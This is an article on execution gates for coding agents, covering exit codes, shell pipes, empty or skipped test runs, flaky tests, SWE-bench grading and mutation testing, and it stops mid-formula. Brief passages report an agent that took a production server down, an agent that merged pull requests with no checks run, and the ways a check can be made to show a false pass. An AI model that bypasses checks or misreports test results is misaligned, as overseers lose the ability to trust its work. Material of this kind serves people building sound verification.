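# Execution gates for coding agents: what test suites, browser smoke runs and exit codes can and cannot verify

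## What is an execution gate, and how does it reach a verdict?

An execution gate is a check that runs the code a coding agent has produced and admits or blocks it based on the result. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and responds to their output until it reports that the task is done. That report comes from the same process that wrote the code, so the gate relies instead on the result of running the code, such as a compiler error or a failed test.

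Software teams tested changes before accepting them long before language models wrote code. Researchers adopted the practice to measure agents, and developers now also run tests while an agent is still working, to keep it from stopping too early.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands and file edits, records the results and determines when a task ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of 300 programming tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. For this reason, *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 110 programming tasks inside games built on Unreal Engine 5, scores pairs of model and harness.

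### Tests, oracles and exit codes

In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the function `kernS` once crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test that came with the fix, which OpenAI reprints, calls `kernS` on that string and asserts that the result equals the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. The assertion is the oracle, the part of a check that separates right behaviour from wrong. Without it, the test would still fail if `kernS` crashed, but it would pass if `kernS` returned the wrong expression.

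A test suite is a collection of such tests, usually at several scales. La and colleagues illustrate the scales with a character's health in a multiplayer game. A unit test runs the damage calculation in isolation and checks the result. An integration test puts a character into a game world and checks that the damage reaches the character. An end-to-end test starts a whole session, with a server and a connected player, and checks that the player's copy of the game receives the new health value. The unit test can pass even if the server never sends that value, because the damage formula can still be correct.

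A smoke run is a short scripted run of the assembled application. For a web shop, a script might open the site in a browser, add an item to the basket and check that the checkout page appears. Its oracle checks only basic behaviour, such as whether a page loaded or a button responded, but the run exercises every layer of the application at once.

All of these run as processes. When a process finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to whatever started it. By convention, 0 means success. The Python test runner pytest, for example, returns 0 when all tests passed and 1 when some failed. Many gates check only the exit code, which is risky because a runner can also return 0 when it finds no tests to run.

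### One change on its way through

Suppose an agent has just repaired `kernS`. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on operating such systems, describes the gate the repair should now go through. Jarmak calls the evidence for this part of the book thin, so the design is best read as an engineer's reasoned recommendation.

One design divides authority among the agent, a sandbox controller and a release controller. The agent controls only the change it proposes. The sandbox controller manages the environment in which the code runs, and only it can start a run. The release controller manages everything downstream, such as the main branch or the live service, and changes it only after the sandbox returns an admissible result. This separation prevents an agent from turning a claim of success into a release by writing "passed" into a status field or by choosing which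 results to pass on.

The gate first fixes the version to be tested, in practice a commit, which is a snapshot of the codebase with an identifier computed from its contents. The verdict applies only to that commit, so if the agent changes even one line afterwards, the new version is unverified. This rule is easy to break by accident. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the manual for a widely used set of agent tasks, warns that the benchmark's harness stores results by run name and task. A user who submits a different patch under the same run name gets the old patch's result, and the new patch never runs.

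Next the controller builds a clean sandbox, normally a container, which is an isolated environment started from a stored image. Reusing a workspace saves setup work, but files, caches and background processes from an earlier attempt can make a later one pass or fail. La and colleagues grade each submission in a fresh container, separate from the one the agent worked in, and only then copy in the tests, replacing any test directory the agent left behind.

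The command comes from a contract written before the candidate first failed. Jarmak's example contract, a few lines long, names one command and expects exit status 0. It also requires a test report and a built package, both non-empty, allows twelve minutes and denies network access. It requires the files because a wrapper script can exit successfully even if it skipped the step that was supposed to produce them. Where it matters, the controller can also compare the number of tests that ran with the number expected. La and colleagues' grader does this, and fails a submission if it finds no tests or if fewer tests complete than it found.

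Limits on time, memory, processor use, disk space and number of processes keep a runaway program from using up the machine's resources. Blocking network access is partly a security measure, but it also helps keep results repeatable. Code that downloads an undeclared library at run time may pass today and fail next week, even if the code hasn't changed. The UK AI Security Institute's implementation of *SWE-bench* therefore keeps the sandbox off the internet unless the user asks for access.

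The controller captures the command's exit status, both output streams and any limit it hit while running. The SWE-bench harness keeps a folder for each task, where anyone who later doubts the verdict can start checking it. The folder contains the patch, the script that ran the tests, the tests' full output, the harness's log and the result.

Then the gate computes the verdict and records it, and it should do nothing more. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, a 2026 case study, requires the verifying step to be read-only. If that step silently repaired a borderline patch and then reported success, the log would no longer show whether the patch had passed as submitted or only after repair. The original SWE-bench pipeline departed slightly from this rule. When a model's patch file would not apply, the harness removed surplus lines, recalculated the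 headers and tried again. This changed the patch's format but not the proposed code. In one GPT-4 configuration, 59 of the 85 patches that applied had needed this repair.

A failed candidate goes back to the agent with the evidence. Jarmak would send the command, the version, the exit status, the failed check with its diagnostic, any limit reached and a pointer to the full record. She prefers to extract these mechanically rather than have another model summarize them, because that model might leave out the line that contradicts its own diagnosis. If hidden tests produce the final score in an evaluation, the agent should see their error messages only where a deployed agent would have an equivalent source of feedback. Otherwise the experiment measures an agent with help that no user can give it. The agent then writes a new version and the sequence starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

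### Timeouts and broken environments

Some runs end in neither a pass nor a fail, for example because the container image fails to download or the browser for a smoke run never starts. Such an infrastructure error carries no information about the code. Recording it as a failure would count a broken machine against the agent, and letting the change through unchecked would be worse. Jarmak recommends blocking the change, repeating the run, and counting the error separately. The separate count is necessary because a benchmark that silently drops broken runs scores a different sample of attempts from the one its designers drew.

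A timeout is harder to classify because its possible causes look the same from outside. The patch may contain an infinite loop, which is a defect, but the machine may also have been overloaded, or the limit may have been too short for a suite that was always slow. Jarmak therefore records a timeout separately from a failed assertion, along with the name of the limit that was exceeded. Benchmarks have to produce a score, so they classify timeouts more coarsely.

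| What happened | Jarmak's gate | SWE-bench's harness | La and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A required test failed | Fail | "Unresolved" | Fail |
| The tests hit the time limit | Separate outcome that names the limit | "Error": no result for this task | Fail |
| The environment broke | Infrastructure error: blocks the change, allows a retry | Flagged as a likely infrastructure failure, but still inside "unresolved" or "error" | Agent's attempt repeated under a fixed policy if a fault cut it short |

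The SWE-bench harness also has a label for ambiguous failures, which either the environment or the patch could have caused. Tasks with this label or the infrastructure flag still count toward the total, so a broken container lowers an agent's score unless someone reads the log and reruns the task. One reason OpenAI gave for revising the benchmark in 2024 was that environments were hard to set up reliably, which had made tests fail regardless of the patch.

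### Where the scheme comes from

Earlier coding benchmarks such as HumanEval ran unit tests on self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) extended this kind of check to whole repositories, and most later work on agents builds on its approach.

On the hosting site GitHub, users report bugs and request features as "issues", and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review and merge. The authors collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files, which left 11,407 candidates. They ran each candidate's tests twice, once before applying the developer's fix and once after, and compared the logs.

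The comparison identifies two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, such as the `kernS` test, failed before the repair and passed after it, so they are used to check whether the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times and are used to check that the repair didn't break existing behavior. A candidate task needed at least one fail-to-pass test to stay in the benchmark, and 2,294 tasks remained.

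An agent later receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it was before the repair, but not the tests. The harness restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test command. The patch passes if and only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test for the task appears in the log with the status "pass". A test that is missing from the log counts as failed, so a patch cannot pass just by keeping tests from running.

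Agents get no partial credit, so one that fixes the bug but breaks one old test gets the same result as one that submits nothing.

The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The 51 can give a false sense of coverage, because the harness runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. A patch that breaks code elsewhere in the project can therefore still count as a success.

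A test can fail before the repair because the behaviour is wrong, or because the test could not run at all, for instance when it calls a function that does not exist yet. In the second case, an agent could pass only by guessing the name the original developer chose. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose pre-repair log contained the Python errors typical of this. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which automates the construction of such benchmarks across several programming languages, calls this pattern "error2pass" and also finds these tasks unsuitable, since they can make models look weaker than they are.

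When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors that apply the scheme to Java and other languages, visual tasks and longer assignments. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task selection it helped make. It says in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores had come to reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. This objection concerns the choice of tasks, and the successor OpenAI recommends, SWE-bench Pro, is from the same family of benchmarks.

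### Where gates sit in daily use

The loosest arrangement is a prompt that tells the agent to run the tests and keep going until they pass. The agent runs the check and reads the result, so nothing outside the agent enforces the check. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a practical guide, starts with this arrangement and then tightens the control step by step. In a tighter arrangement, a Claude Code user can set a condition for the whole session, and a separate evaluator checks it after every move.

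Hooks are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before a command executes or when the agent is about to end its turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, a script that runs before a command can deny a destructive deletion, and Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. A script that runs at the end of the turn can run the test suite and keep the agent from stopping if tests fail. According to *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, an independent reference, exit code 2 from such a hook keeps Claude from stopping, while other non-zero codes do not block. Since pytest returns 1 when tests fail, a hook that passed on pytest's exit code would let the agent finish with a failing suite, so the script has to convert the 1 to a 2. It also needs a limit on how many times it can keep the agent working, or an agent that cannot solve the task will go on trying.

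Continuous integration is a service that runs the test suite on its own machines each time somebody uploads a commit to the shared repository, so leftover state on the agent's machine can't affect the result. The merge gate on the hosting site then blocks the change from the main branch until the required checks have passed. Two changes can each pass alone but fail together, so careful teams also test the merged version. A gate can also guard a release. One of Jarmak's own tools blocks a release unless the two most recent full acceptance runs both passed.

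The hook gives the agent feedback within seconds or minutes, while the agent can still use it. The merge gate is slower and harder for the agent to reach, and it protects everyone else who works on the code.

### What "deterministic" means

Engineers call this kind of gate deterministic, meaning that code computes the verdict without a model's opinion and that a rerun on the same version should give the same answer. A check can run every time and still not be deterministic in this sense. Jarmak's own workflow system, for example, checks at the end of every turn that the promised output files exist and contain data, but a model inspects the files, so she treats its judgement as advice only.

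*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a strict kind of execution gate. Verus, a program verifier, must accept the agent's code, and each additional gate is a pure predicate, a yes-or-no function of recorded inputs alone, so the same record always gives the same answer. The inputs are a snapshot of the code that the harness takes before the agent begins, the code before and after the current round, the target module, the list of edited files and the list of commands the agent issued. The harness stores the snapshot out of the agent's reach so that the agent cannot satisfy a comparison by editing both sides of it.

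Unlike the value of a predicate, the result of running a program can depend on the clock, random numbers, the order in which parallel processes finish and the installed libraries. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs SWE-bench at scale, points out that the benchmark's build files generally do not fix the versions of the libraries they install. Images built from the same files at different times may therefore differ. Reusing a stored image avoids this problem.

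*GameEngineBench* is a demanding case because a game engine does not run in fixed steps, so physics, computer-controlled characters and network messages can land on different frames from one run to the next. La and colleagues aimed for identical verdicts rather than identical runs. Their tests start from scripted positions and wait for a condition to come true within a time budget, rather than checking one particular frame. To see whether the verdicts were repeatable, they regraded all 1,210 submissions, from eleven pairings of model and harness on 110 tasks, on fresh machines. Every verdict stayed the same, although 10 of the 11,307 individual test results differed.

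The absence of any changes in 1,210 regrades is a strong result, but it doesn't prove a zero error rate. If the regrades count as independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. The all-or-nothing rule also helps keep verdicts stable, because only 284 submissions had passed, and one unstable result doesn't change the verdict on a submission that fails several tests. The remaining instability came from machine load, a familiar cause: one test of the reference solutions failed twice on a busy machine and passed when rerun on an idle one. The repeatability applies only to the grading, since the same agent may well write different code if given the same task again.

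### Repeatable and correct

A gate can return the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task in which the issue reported that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a function's `copy` argument. The test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. A sensible repair fails that test on every run, an error called a false reject.

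False accepts are harder to notice because nobody complains about code that got through. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested its deterministic gates on deliberately broken work. The gates accepted none of the first set of faults. The same gates produced 14 false accepts out of 60 on a second set, which was built around a class of fault that the first could not contain. The paper concludes that the earlier zero showed only that the first set could expose no more errors in the gates, and did not measure the gates' quality.

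*GameEngineBench* allows the same separation on agents' real work. Of the 1,210 submissions, 493 passed everything short of the end-to-end tests, and 209 of those failed at least one end-to-end test. Some suites contain no integration tests, and among the tasks that have them, the figure is 69 of 269. A gate without the end-to-end tests would have admitted all 209, and there is no reason to think a second grading would have caught them.

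La and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the verdicts are correct, which a rerun cannot show. First, they planted single faults in copies of the reference solutions, and the full test suites rejected 550 of the 567 faulty copies. They call this rate optimistic because they had used the same faults to find and fix weak tests. Second, two game development experts reviewed 195 of the graded submissions against the written specifications. They initially disagreed about 3 of the 30 submissions that both judged, but after discussion they upheld all 195 verdicts. This is better support than most benchmarks have, but it covers only a sample.

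The result of an execution gate is often called "ground truth", which is accurate for the claim that a particular version, run with a particular command in a particular environment, produced a particular output. The agent's confidence and the wording of its report don't affect that result. Whether the code does what its users need is a separate claim, and the gate supports it only to the extent that the oracle checks it. The `kernS` test, for example, establishes that one expression now produces the correct result. Jarmak advises recording the narrowest claim that the run justifies, such as that a version may proceed to further tests or may be built. She sends work that has no executable oracle, such as a proposal for a system's architecture, to a separate process of human or model judgement.

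## When does exit code 0 not mean that the tests passed?

Exit code 0 means that one process exited successfully. In a gate, that process is often a shell rather than the test runner, and the shell's exit code depends on how the command line is written. Even when the exit code comes from the test runner, the runner may have run only part of the suite, or none of it.

### How the shell arrives at its number

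A shell such as Bash keeps the latest exit code in a variable called `$?`. A script normally returns the exit code of the last command it ran, so a script that runs pytest and then prints "done" returns 0 whenever the printing works, even if tests failed.

A pipe, written `|`, feeds one program's output into another. Agents often pipe test output into `tail` or `head`, which print only the last or first lines, presumably to keep long logs out of the limited text a model can read at once. In an audit of 150 sessions that Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Tests bestanden?*, 1,514 of 2,084 test runs went through one of the two. Suppose that one of a web shop's 42 tests fails:

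```
$ pytest | tail -n 2
FAILED test_cart.py::test_total - assert 90 == 100
1 failed, 41 passed in 2.31s
$ echo $?
0
$ set -o pipefail
$ pytest | tail -n 2
FAILED test_cart.py::test_total - assert 90 == 100
1 failed, 41 passed in 2.28s
$ echo $?
1
```

In the first run, pytest finds the failure and exits with 1. `tail` prints the last two lines of pytest's output and exits with 0 because it ran without error. Bash waits for both programs to finish and then, according to *Pipelines* in GNU's Bash manual, returns the status of the last command, which is `tail`'s 0. With the `pipefail` option on, Bash instead returns the rightmost non-zero status, or 0 if every command succeeded. Here that is pytest's 1.

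The printed output was correct both times, so an agent that reads "1 failed" still learns about the failure, but a gate that checks only the exit code misses it. Using `head` instead of `tail` also cuts off the summary at the end of a long log.

Even with `pipefail`, a pipe can return the wrong exit code for a test run. `pytest | grep FAILED` prints only the lines that contain "FAILED", and `grep` returns 0 if it finds a match and 1 if it doesn't. Without `pipefail`, a failing suite therefore returns 0 and a passing suite returns 1. With `pipefail`, both return 1. `head` can also cause a false reject, because it exits after printing its lines, and a runner that is still writing to the closed pipe may then crash. Some older and simpler shells also lack the option. *Add set -o pipefail* (Weeks), the request that led to the option's acceptance into the POSIX standard for shells, traces it to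 a 1998 version of the Korn shell and lists the shells that had adopted it since.

Another option, `set -e`, stops a script at the first failing command. It would fix the two-line script but not the pipe because, according to Bash's manual, it ignores the failure of any command in a pipeline except the last. Ramey (2023), who maintains Bash, clarified on its mailing list that the earlier command still fails, and that the rule concerns only how that failure affects the pipeline's exit status.

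Scripts can also discard a failure on purpose. In `pytest || true`, if pytest fails, the shell runs `true`, a program that always succeeds, so the line returns 0. Developers write this for optional steps such as deleting temporary files, but it hides test failures when it ends up on the line that runs the tests. `pipefail` can't recover the lost code. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, a search that found nothing, followed by `|| true`, appears as 0 in `PIPESTATUS`, Bash's list of the status of every command in the last pipeline. Starting a command in the background with `&` also returns 0, even if the command later fails.

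To avoid this, the gate should start the runner directly, write the output to a file, and save the exit code before anything else runs. It can then show the agent the last lines of the file. A wrapper can still hide a failure, because the project's own test command, such as `npm test`, is often a line of shell with a pipe or a `|| true` inside it. The test report that the acceptance contract requires helps if it lists each test with its result. Jest, a test runner for JavaScript, can write one as JSON with `--json` and `--outputFile`, and Go can produce one with `-json`. The gate must delete any earlier report first, or a run that crashes immediately will leave the old one in place.

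### Runs with few tests or none

pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes, and 5 means that pytest collected no tests. A gate that admits only 0 therefore blocks an empty run. An end-of-turn hook in Claude Code should convert every non-zero code to a 2, not only pytest's 1. Otherwise the agent could stop after a 5, a 3 (an internal error in pytest) or a 4 (a mistake in the command line). The hook also can't count on seeing the 5, since some projects prefer an empty run to succeed and pytest's documentation points them to a plugin that changes the code.

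Jest has an option for the same purpose, `--passWithNoTests`. According to an older Jest manual page, Jest "will not fail if no tests are found" when this option is set, which implies that it fails without it. If a project sets the option permanently, a run with a misspelt path passes without running any tests.

By design, `go test` returns 0 both when a package has no test files and when no test matches the name the user gave. In the first case it prints `[no test files]`. In the second it prints `ok` followed by `[no tests to run]`, and one of Go's own tests checks for exactly that line. A proposal on Go's issue tracker would make the second case fail, on the grounds that a filter with no match is probably a mistake and that the warning is easy to miss or disappears when another tool, such as an editor, runs the tests. In Go's current source, `go test` still prints `ok`.

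A gate also can't rely on searching the output for Go's "no tests to run" warning. A Go bug report from 2021, still open in 2026, shows the results of running the `archive/tar` package's tests with three filters that match no subtests (tests defined inside other tests). The filter `TestWrite/nomatchinghere` produced the warning, but `/nomatchinghere` and `Test/nomatchinghere` gave `ok` without it. This happens because a parent test can create subtests while it runs, so Go has to run the parent tests to find out whether a filter matches anything.

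A test may also fail to run because of its name. Go looks for tests only in files whose names end in `_test.go`, and the function name must not have a lower-case letter right after `Test`, so Go runs `TestTotal` but not `Testtotal`. Example functions, which double as documentation, run only if they contain a comment with the expected output. Otherwise, Go compiles them without running them.

Skipped tests are harder to notice because none of pytest's seven exit codes indicates them. Tests often skip themselves for good reason, for instance when the machine has no database, so a run in such a sandbox can return 0 even though every test that needs a database was skipped. A Go package can define a function, `TestMain`, that controls the whole test run. If it exits with 0 before running any tests, Go prints `ok`. A comment in *test exit*, another of Go's own tests, describes this as a common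 way to skip an entire package, and the message explaining the skip appears only in verbose mode. Go does guard against an ordinary test ending the process with code 0 halfway through, by turning that exit into a crash.

A filter that matches some tests is more deceptive, because those tests did run and pass. Jest's documentation describes filters by test name, path, earlier failure and shard (one part of a suite split across several machines). Its `-o` option selects tests related to uncommitted changes, so it selects nothing if an agent has already committed its work. It also relies on a static map of which files import which, so it can't follow imports chosen at runtime. Go has `-run` and `-skip`, as well as `-short`, which lets slow tests do less. These options are useful while an agent is working, but they become a problem when the agent or the gate reports the result as a pass for the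 whole suite.

Jest can also pass a test without checking anything. A snapshot test compares a program's output with a stored copy. The first time the test runs, there is no copy, so Jest stores whatever the code produced and passes the test. With the `--ci` option, Jest fails the test instead, and a developer has to approve the new snapshot in a separate run. The option won't catch errors in a snapshot stored earlier from faulty code.

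The remedy for all of these faults except the snapshot is to compare the tests that ran with the tests that should have run. A gate can list the expected tests from a trusted version before the agent starts, then check the report against that list. Comparing names is better than comparing counts, because an agent can delete one test and add another without changing the count. Each listed test must also be reported as "passed", as in SWE-bench's harness, because skipped tests may appear in the report too.

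The list has limits too. Go's `-list` option prints only top-level tests, so a missing subtest goes unnoticed. A list written before a feature was added can't include that feature's tests. If a developer renames a test for a good reason, the gate blocks the change until someone updates the list.

### Old results and other builds

Go can print a pass without rerunning the test. When a user names packages on the command line, as in `go test ./...`, Go stores each package's successful result and may later reprint the output with `(cached)` in place of the running time. It does this only if the compiled test program is identical, the options all come from a short list, and the files and environment variables that the test read have not changed.

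Under those conditions Go's cached result usually still holds, but the source code shows where it may not. Go does not recheck files outside the project's source root, and for ordinary files it compares size and modification time rather than contents. It also does not track databases or web services that the test contacted. Go caches only passes, so a test that fails at random runs again next time, but once it passes, Go reuses that result until an input changes. The option `-count=1` forces a fresh run. Jest also keeps a cache, but according to Debian's *jest.js* manual page it holds transformed source code, so the tests still run.

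Without a package name, `go test` tests only the package in the current directory, so an agent that has moved into a subfolder can get `ok` for one package out of fifty.

Sometimes the tests run against a different build from the one users get. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case from a social app that Meiklejohn built with Claude Code. He had asked for a tool to measure which parts of the server the tests exercised. The tool worked on a server compiled with Go's coverage option. But Claude had put part of the tool into the production server, which the deployment compiled without that option. The production server crashed on startup and took the site down.

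Jarmak's acceptance record lists the commit, the version of the codebase the change was applied to, the version of the checker, its configuration and environment, the times, and the raw result. If the record isn't enough to confirm that the check ran on the intended version, its status is "indeterminate", and the gate repeats the check, as it would after an infrastructure error. This rule also excludes stale runs, which finished before the agent's last edit.

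The commit alone would not be enough, because it doesn't identify the installed libraries or the machine. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 patches from the published archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test verdicts to choose its best version. When the researchers rebuilt the container images, 16 verdicts (0.83%) changed, although the patches were the same and each verdict was already the majority of three runs.

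Freezing the environment can also make working patches fail. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Pro, Ding and colleagues cut off the network and supplied only the Go libraries that the reference solution needed. Six of 15 accepted patches then failed every run, but all six passed every run once the researchers added the libraries they used. The researchers had picked the tasks because they carried this risk, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen in general.

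### Flaky tests and repeated runs

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. It can block a correct change, or let a faulty one through if someone reruns the suite until it passes.

Suppose a suite contains five flaky tests, each of which independently fails 2% of the time on correct code. Correct code then passes a run with probability 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so about one run in ten is a false failure. With fifty such tests, correct code would pass only 36% of runs.

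Rerunning failed tests can let a real fault through. Suppose another change contains a fault, such as two processes that sometimes write to a file in the wrong order, and half of all runs fail as a result. If the gate accepts a change when any of three runs passes, this one has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting through. The table compares four rules a gate might follow.

| Rule for admitting a change | Sound code admitted | Faulty code admitted |
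| --- | --- | --- |
| One run must pass | 90.4% | 50% |
| At least one of three runs must pass | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| At least two of three runs must pass | 97.4% | 50% |
| All three runs must pass | 73.9% | 12.5% |

A majority vote makes sound code more likely to pass but doesn't help catch this fault, which still passes half the time. Requiring three passes catches most of the faulty changes but also blocks a quarter of the sound ones. Accepting a change if any run passes becomes even less reliable with more attempts. With ten tries, a fault that breaks nine runs out of ten has a 65% chance of passing at least once. An agent told to continue until the tests pass can easily make ten tries, and it may not record the nine that failed.

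In Ding and colleagues' replay, a Python patch that SWE-bench Pro had officially rejected passed one run and failed all the others. A gate that accepted any pass could have let it through. On another task, the reference solution failed one of three runs. The researchers could not drop the task under the rules they had set in advance, so they had to declare that part of the study inconclusive.

Test results rarely changed between repeated runs in the researchers' data. Among accepted patches in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, 222 passed every repeated run. But the researchers had already excluded patches that did not pass three baseline runs, which would have removed some of the flakiness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, 23 of the 1,929 recorded verdicts (1.2%) differed from all six reruns on the first machine. Because the six reruns agreed with each other, a changed environment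 is a more likely explanation than chance, and seven of the 23 differences did not recur on a second machine.

The same agent still ranked first, because it had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and only a handful of verdicts changed. When a gate checks a single code change, one wrong verdict is enough to make the decision wrong.

Build results in ordinary software projects also seem unreliable. Jarmak cites a 2026 preprint by Ge and Zhang on 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of builds on the same commit, and 67.73% of those changed outcome, so about 2.2% of all builds are known to be flaky. The true share could be higher, because developers choose to rerun builds they already suspect, and nobody reran the rest.

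Finding the flaky tests beforehand would help, but a few reruns aren't enough to do that. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky, using different hardware and two detection techniques. Only 62 showed any flakiness, and 61 never gave a different result in 100 runs. Some of those 61 may fail only on certain machines, and others may fail only rarely. A test that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing 100 runs in a row.

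Reading a test's code is not a reliable way to tell whether it is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined three detectors that work this way and traced their high scores to shortcuts in the benchmarks and to how researchers had evaluated them. It argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to decide. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) also relied on code analysis when it compared tests written by agents and by people in open-source projects. It found an average rate of possible flakiness of 0.435 for agents' tests and 0.301 for people's. Agents' tests more often used random values or accessed the disk, while people's tests waited on background work slightly more often. The analysis only identified candidates, so the rates of confirmed flakiness could differ.

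A gate can set the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results before the first run, and keep the result of every attempt. Jarmak gives each retry its own identifier for this purpose. She accepts a retry after an infrastructure problem if the record shows that only the environment differed and that the code and the checker stayed the same. Without such a record, repeated runs select for changes that passed by luck. Rerunning a failing test on the codebase as it was before the change also helps. If the test fails there too, the agent's change is probably not the cause. But a rare failure may not show up in either set of runs, and then the gate can't distinguish an old flaky test from a new intermittent fault.

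### Changes with no checks at all

In the last case, Meiklejohn was building his app when he noticed pull requests that Claude had merged with zero checks passed. None had failed, because none had run, so there was no exit code. Continuous integration still ran afterward, and some runs failed on code that was already in the main branch. By his account, the merges technically satisfied the branch's protection rules, since there were no checks to block on. This is one developer's report about one project, and he doesn't say how many pull requests were involved.

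The merge gate had treated a missing result as a pass. A change that nobody has tested has no failed checks, just as an empty test suite has no failed tests. A safer rule lists the required checks and allows a merge only when each has a recorded pass for the exact commit about to merge. If a result is missing, the gate waits for it and, after a time limit, refers the decision to a person.

This rule doesn't verify what a check runs. A required check called "tests" will satisfy it even if its command ends in `|| true` or finds no tests, so the check still needs its own report and list of expected tests. The rule also protects only merges that go through the gate. A periodic search of the main branch for commits without a recorded pass would find merges that bypassed it, but only after the code has been merged.

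## How often does wrong code pass a test suite that really ran?

Code can be wrong even when every test ran on the right version and passed. On SWE-bench Verified, audits have rejected between 8% and 20% of agents' passing patches. For security fixes, where a check often only tries to reproduce a known crash, the rejection rate ranges from a third to over 40%. These rates depend a good deal on what the auditors count as an error.

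### How a fault gets past the tests

Django, a Python web framework, has an `escape()` function that converts HTML's special characters, such as quotation marks, into codes that browsers display safely. Its `urlize()` function, which turns web addresses in text into links, has to convert those codes back first. The SWE-bench task django-11276 changes the format of the codes, so the developers updated both functions. The agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still handled only the old format.

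Trae's patch passed all the tests. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, found that the tests compare the output of `escape()` with the new format but never send that output to `urlize()`. They added a test that runs text through both functions and checks the finished link. The developers' fix passes this test and Trae's patch fails it.

In that case no test ran the broken code path. Tests can also run the faulty code without checking the property that matters. Django's `Paginator` splits a long list into pages, and one fix made looping over it produce `Page` objects instead of plain lists. The test converted each result to a list before comparing the contents, so it also passed when the code produced plain lists.

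Wrong code sometimes passes a test with a correct assertion because the test's inputs don't expose the bug. One scikit-learn fix depended on whether the code rounds a number or cuts off its decimals, but the original tests used only numbers for which both give the same result.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage gap" for changed code that no test runs, and "semantic blind spot" for code that the tests run without detecting its wrong behavior.

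### Coverage and mutation testing

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, such as the two outcomes of an `if`, that the tests take. A fault in a line that never runs can't make a test fail, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a test with no assertions can produce the same figure as a careful one.

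Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to working code and runs the suite on the changed version, called a mutant. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a web shop charges 5 euros for delivery, and nothing for orders of 50 euros or more:

```
def delivery(total):
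    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

One test checks that an order of 80 euros ships free, and another that an order of 20 euros costs 5 euros to ship. Together they reach 100% line and branch coverage, and both assertions are sensible. If someone changes `>=` to `>` in the free-shipping condition, a customer who spends exactly 50 euros pays for delivery, but both tests still pass. A third test, with an order of exactly 50 euros, fails on the changed code.

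Some mutants aren't faults. If the shop only has whole-euro prices, `total > 49` behaves the same as `total >= 50`, so no test can distinguish them. Somebody has to remove these equivalent mutants, or the suite looks weaker than it is.

In a mutation test, La and colleagues planted 567 faults in the reference solutions of *GameEngineBench*, and their test suites caught 97% of them. SWE-bench Verified did worse in a harsher test by Li and colleagues. They first applied 32 standard edits, such as swapping `==` for `!=` or making a condition always false, to the code around each developer's fix. In 50 of the 500 tasks, at least one of these mutants passed the tests. They then had GPT-5-mini write ten more mutants per task. They gave the model the issue, the fix and the tests, and told it to imitate a plausible developer's mistake that the tests would probably miss. Together, the two methods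 produced at least one mutant that passed the tests in 385 tasks, or 77%.

That 77% describes patches the tests would accept, but agents may rarely write those particular patches. Some of the surviving variants may also be harmless, because the study relied partly on GPT-5-mini to discard equivalent ones. In 211 tasks (42%), the researchers obtained at least one vetted test that the developers' fix passes and a surviving variant fails. The 42% is a firmer estimate of how many tasks have a demonstrable gap in their tests.

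Within those 211 tasks, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in the patched code, and the new tests raised this to 51.6%. Low coverage explains only part of the problem. Two of the researchers examined 77 tasks with survivors and attributed 43 to a narrow choice of inputs, 15 to paths that the tests never took, 13 to weak assertions and 6 to a test environment that was too clean, such as one where a password variable was never set beforehand.

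Yu, Cao and colleagues found something similar when they added tests in stages. Their first batch of new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that still had not run raised this to 198, and adding tests for surviving mutants raised it to 251. A team that wants a stronger gate will therefore probably gain more from mutation testing than from raising coverage by the last few points, although mutation testing takes far more computing time.

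### What a pass is worth

Neither measure gives the probability that a patch is correct once it has passed. That also depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let *c* be the share of the agent's patches that are correct, *r* the suite's false reject rate (the share of correct patches that fail) and *a* its false accept rate (the share of wrong patches that pass). Then:

```
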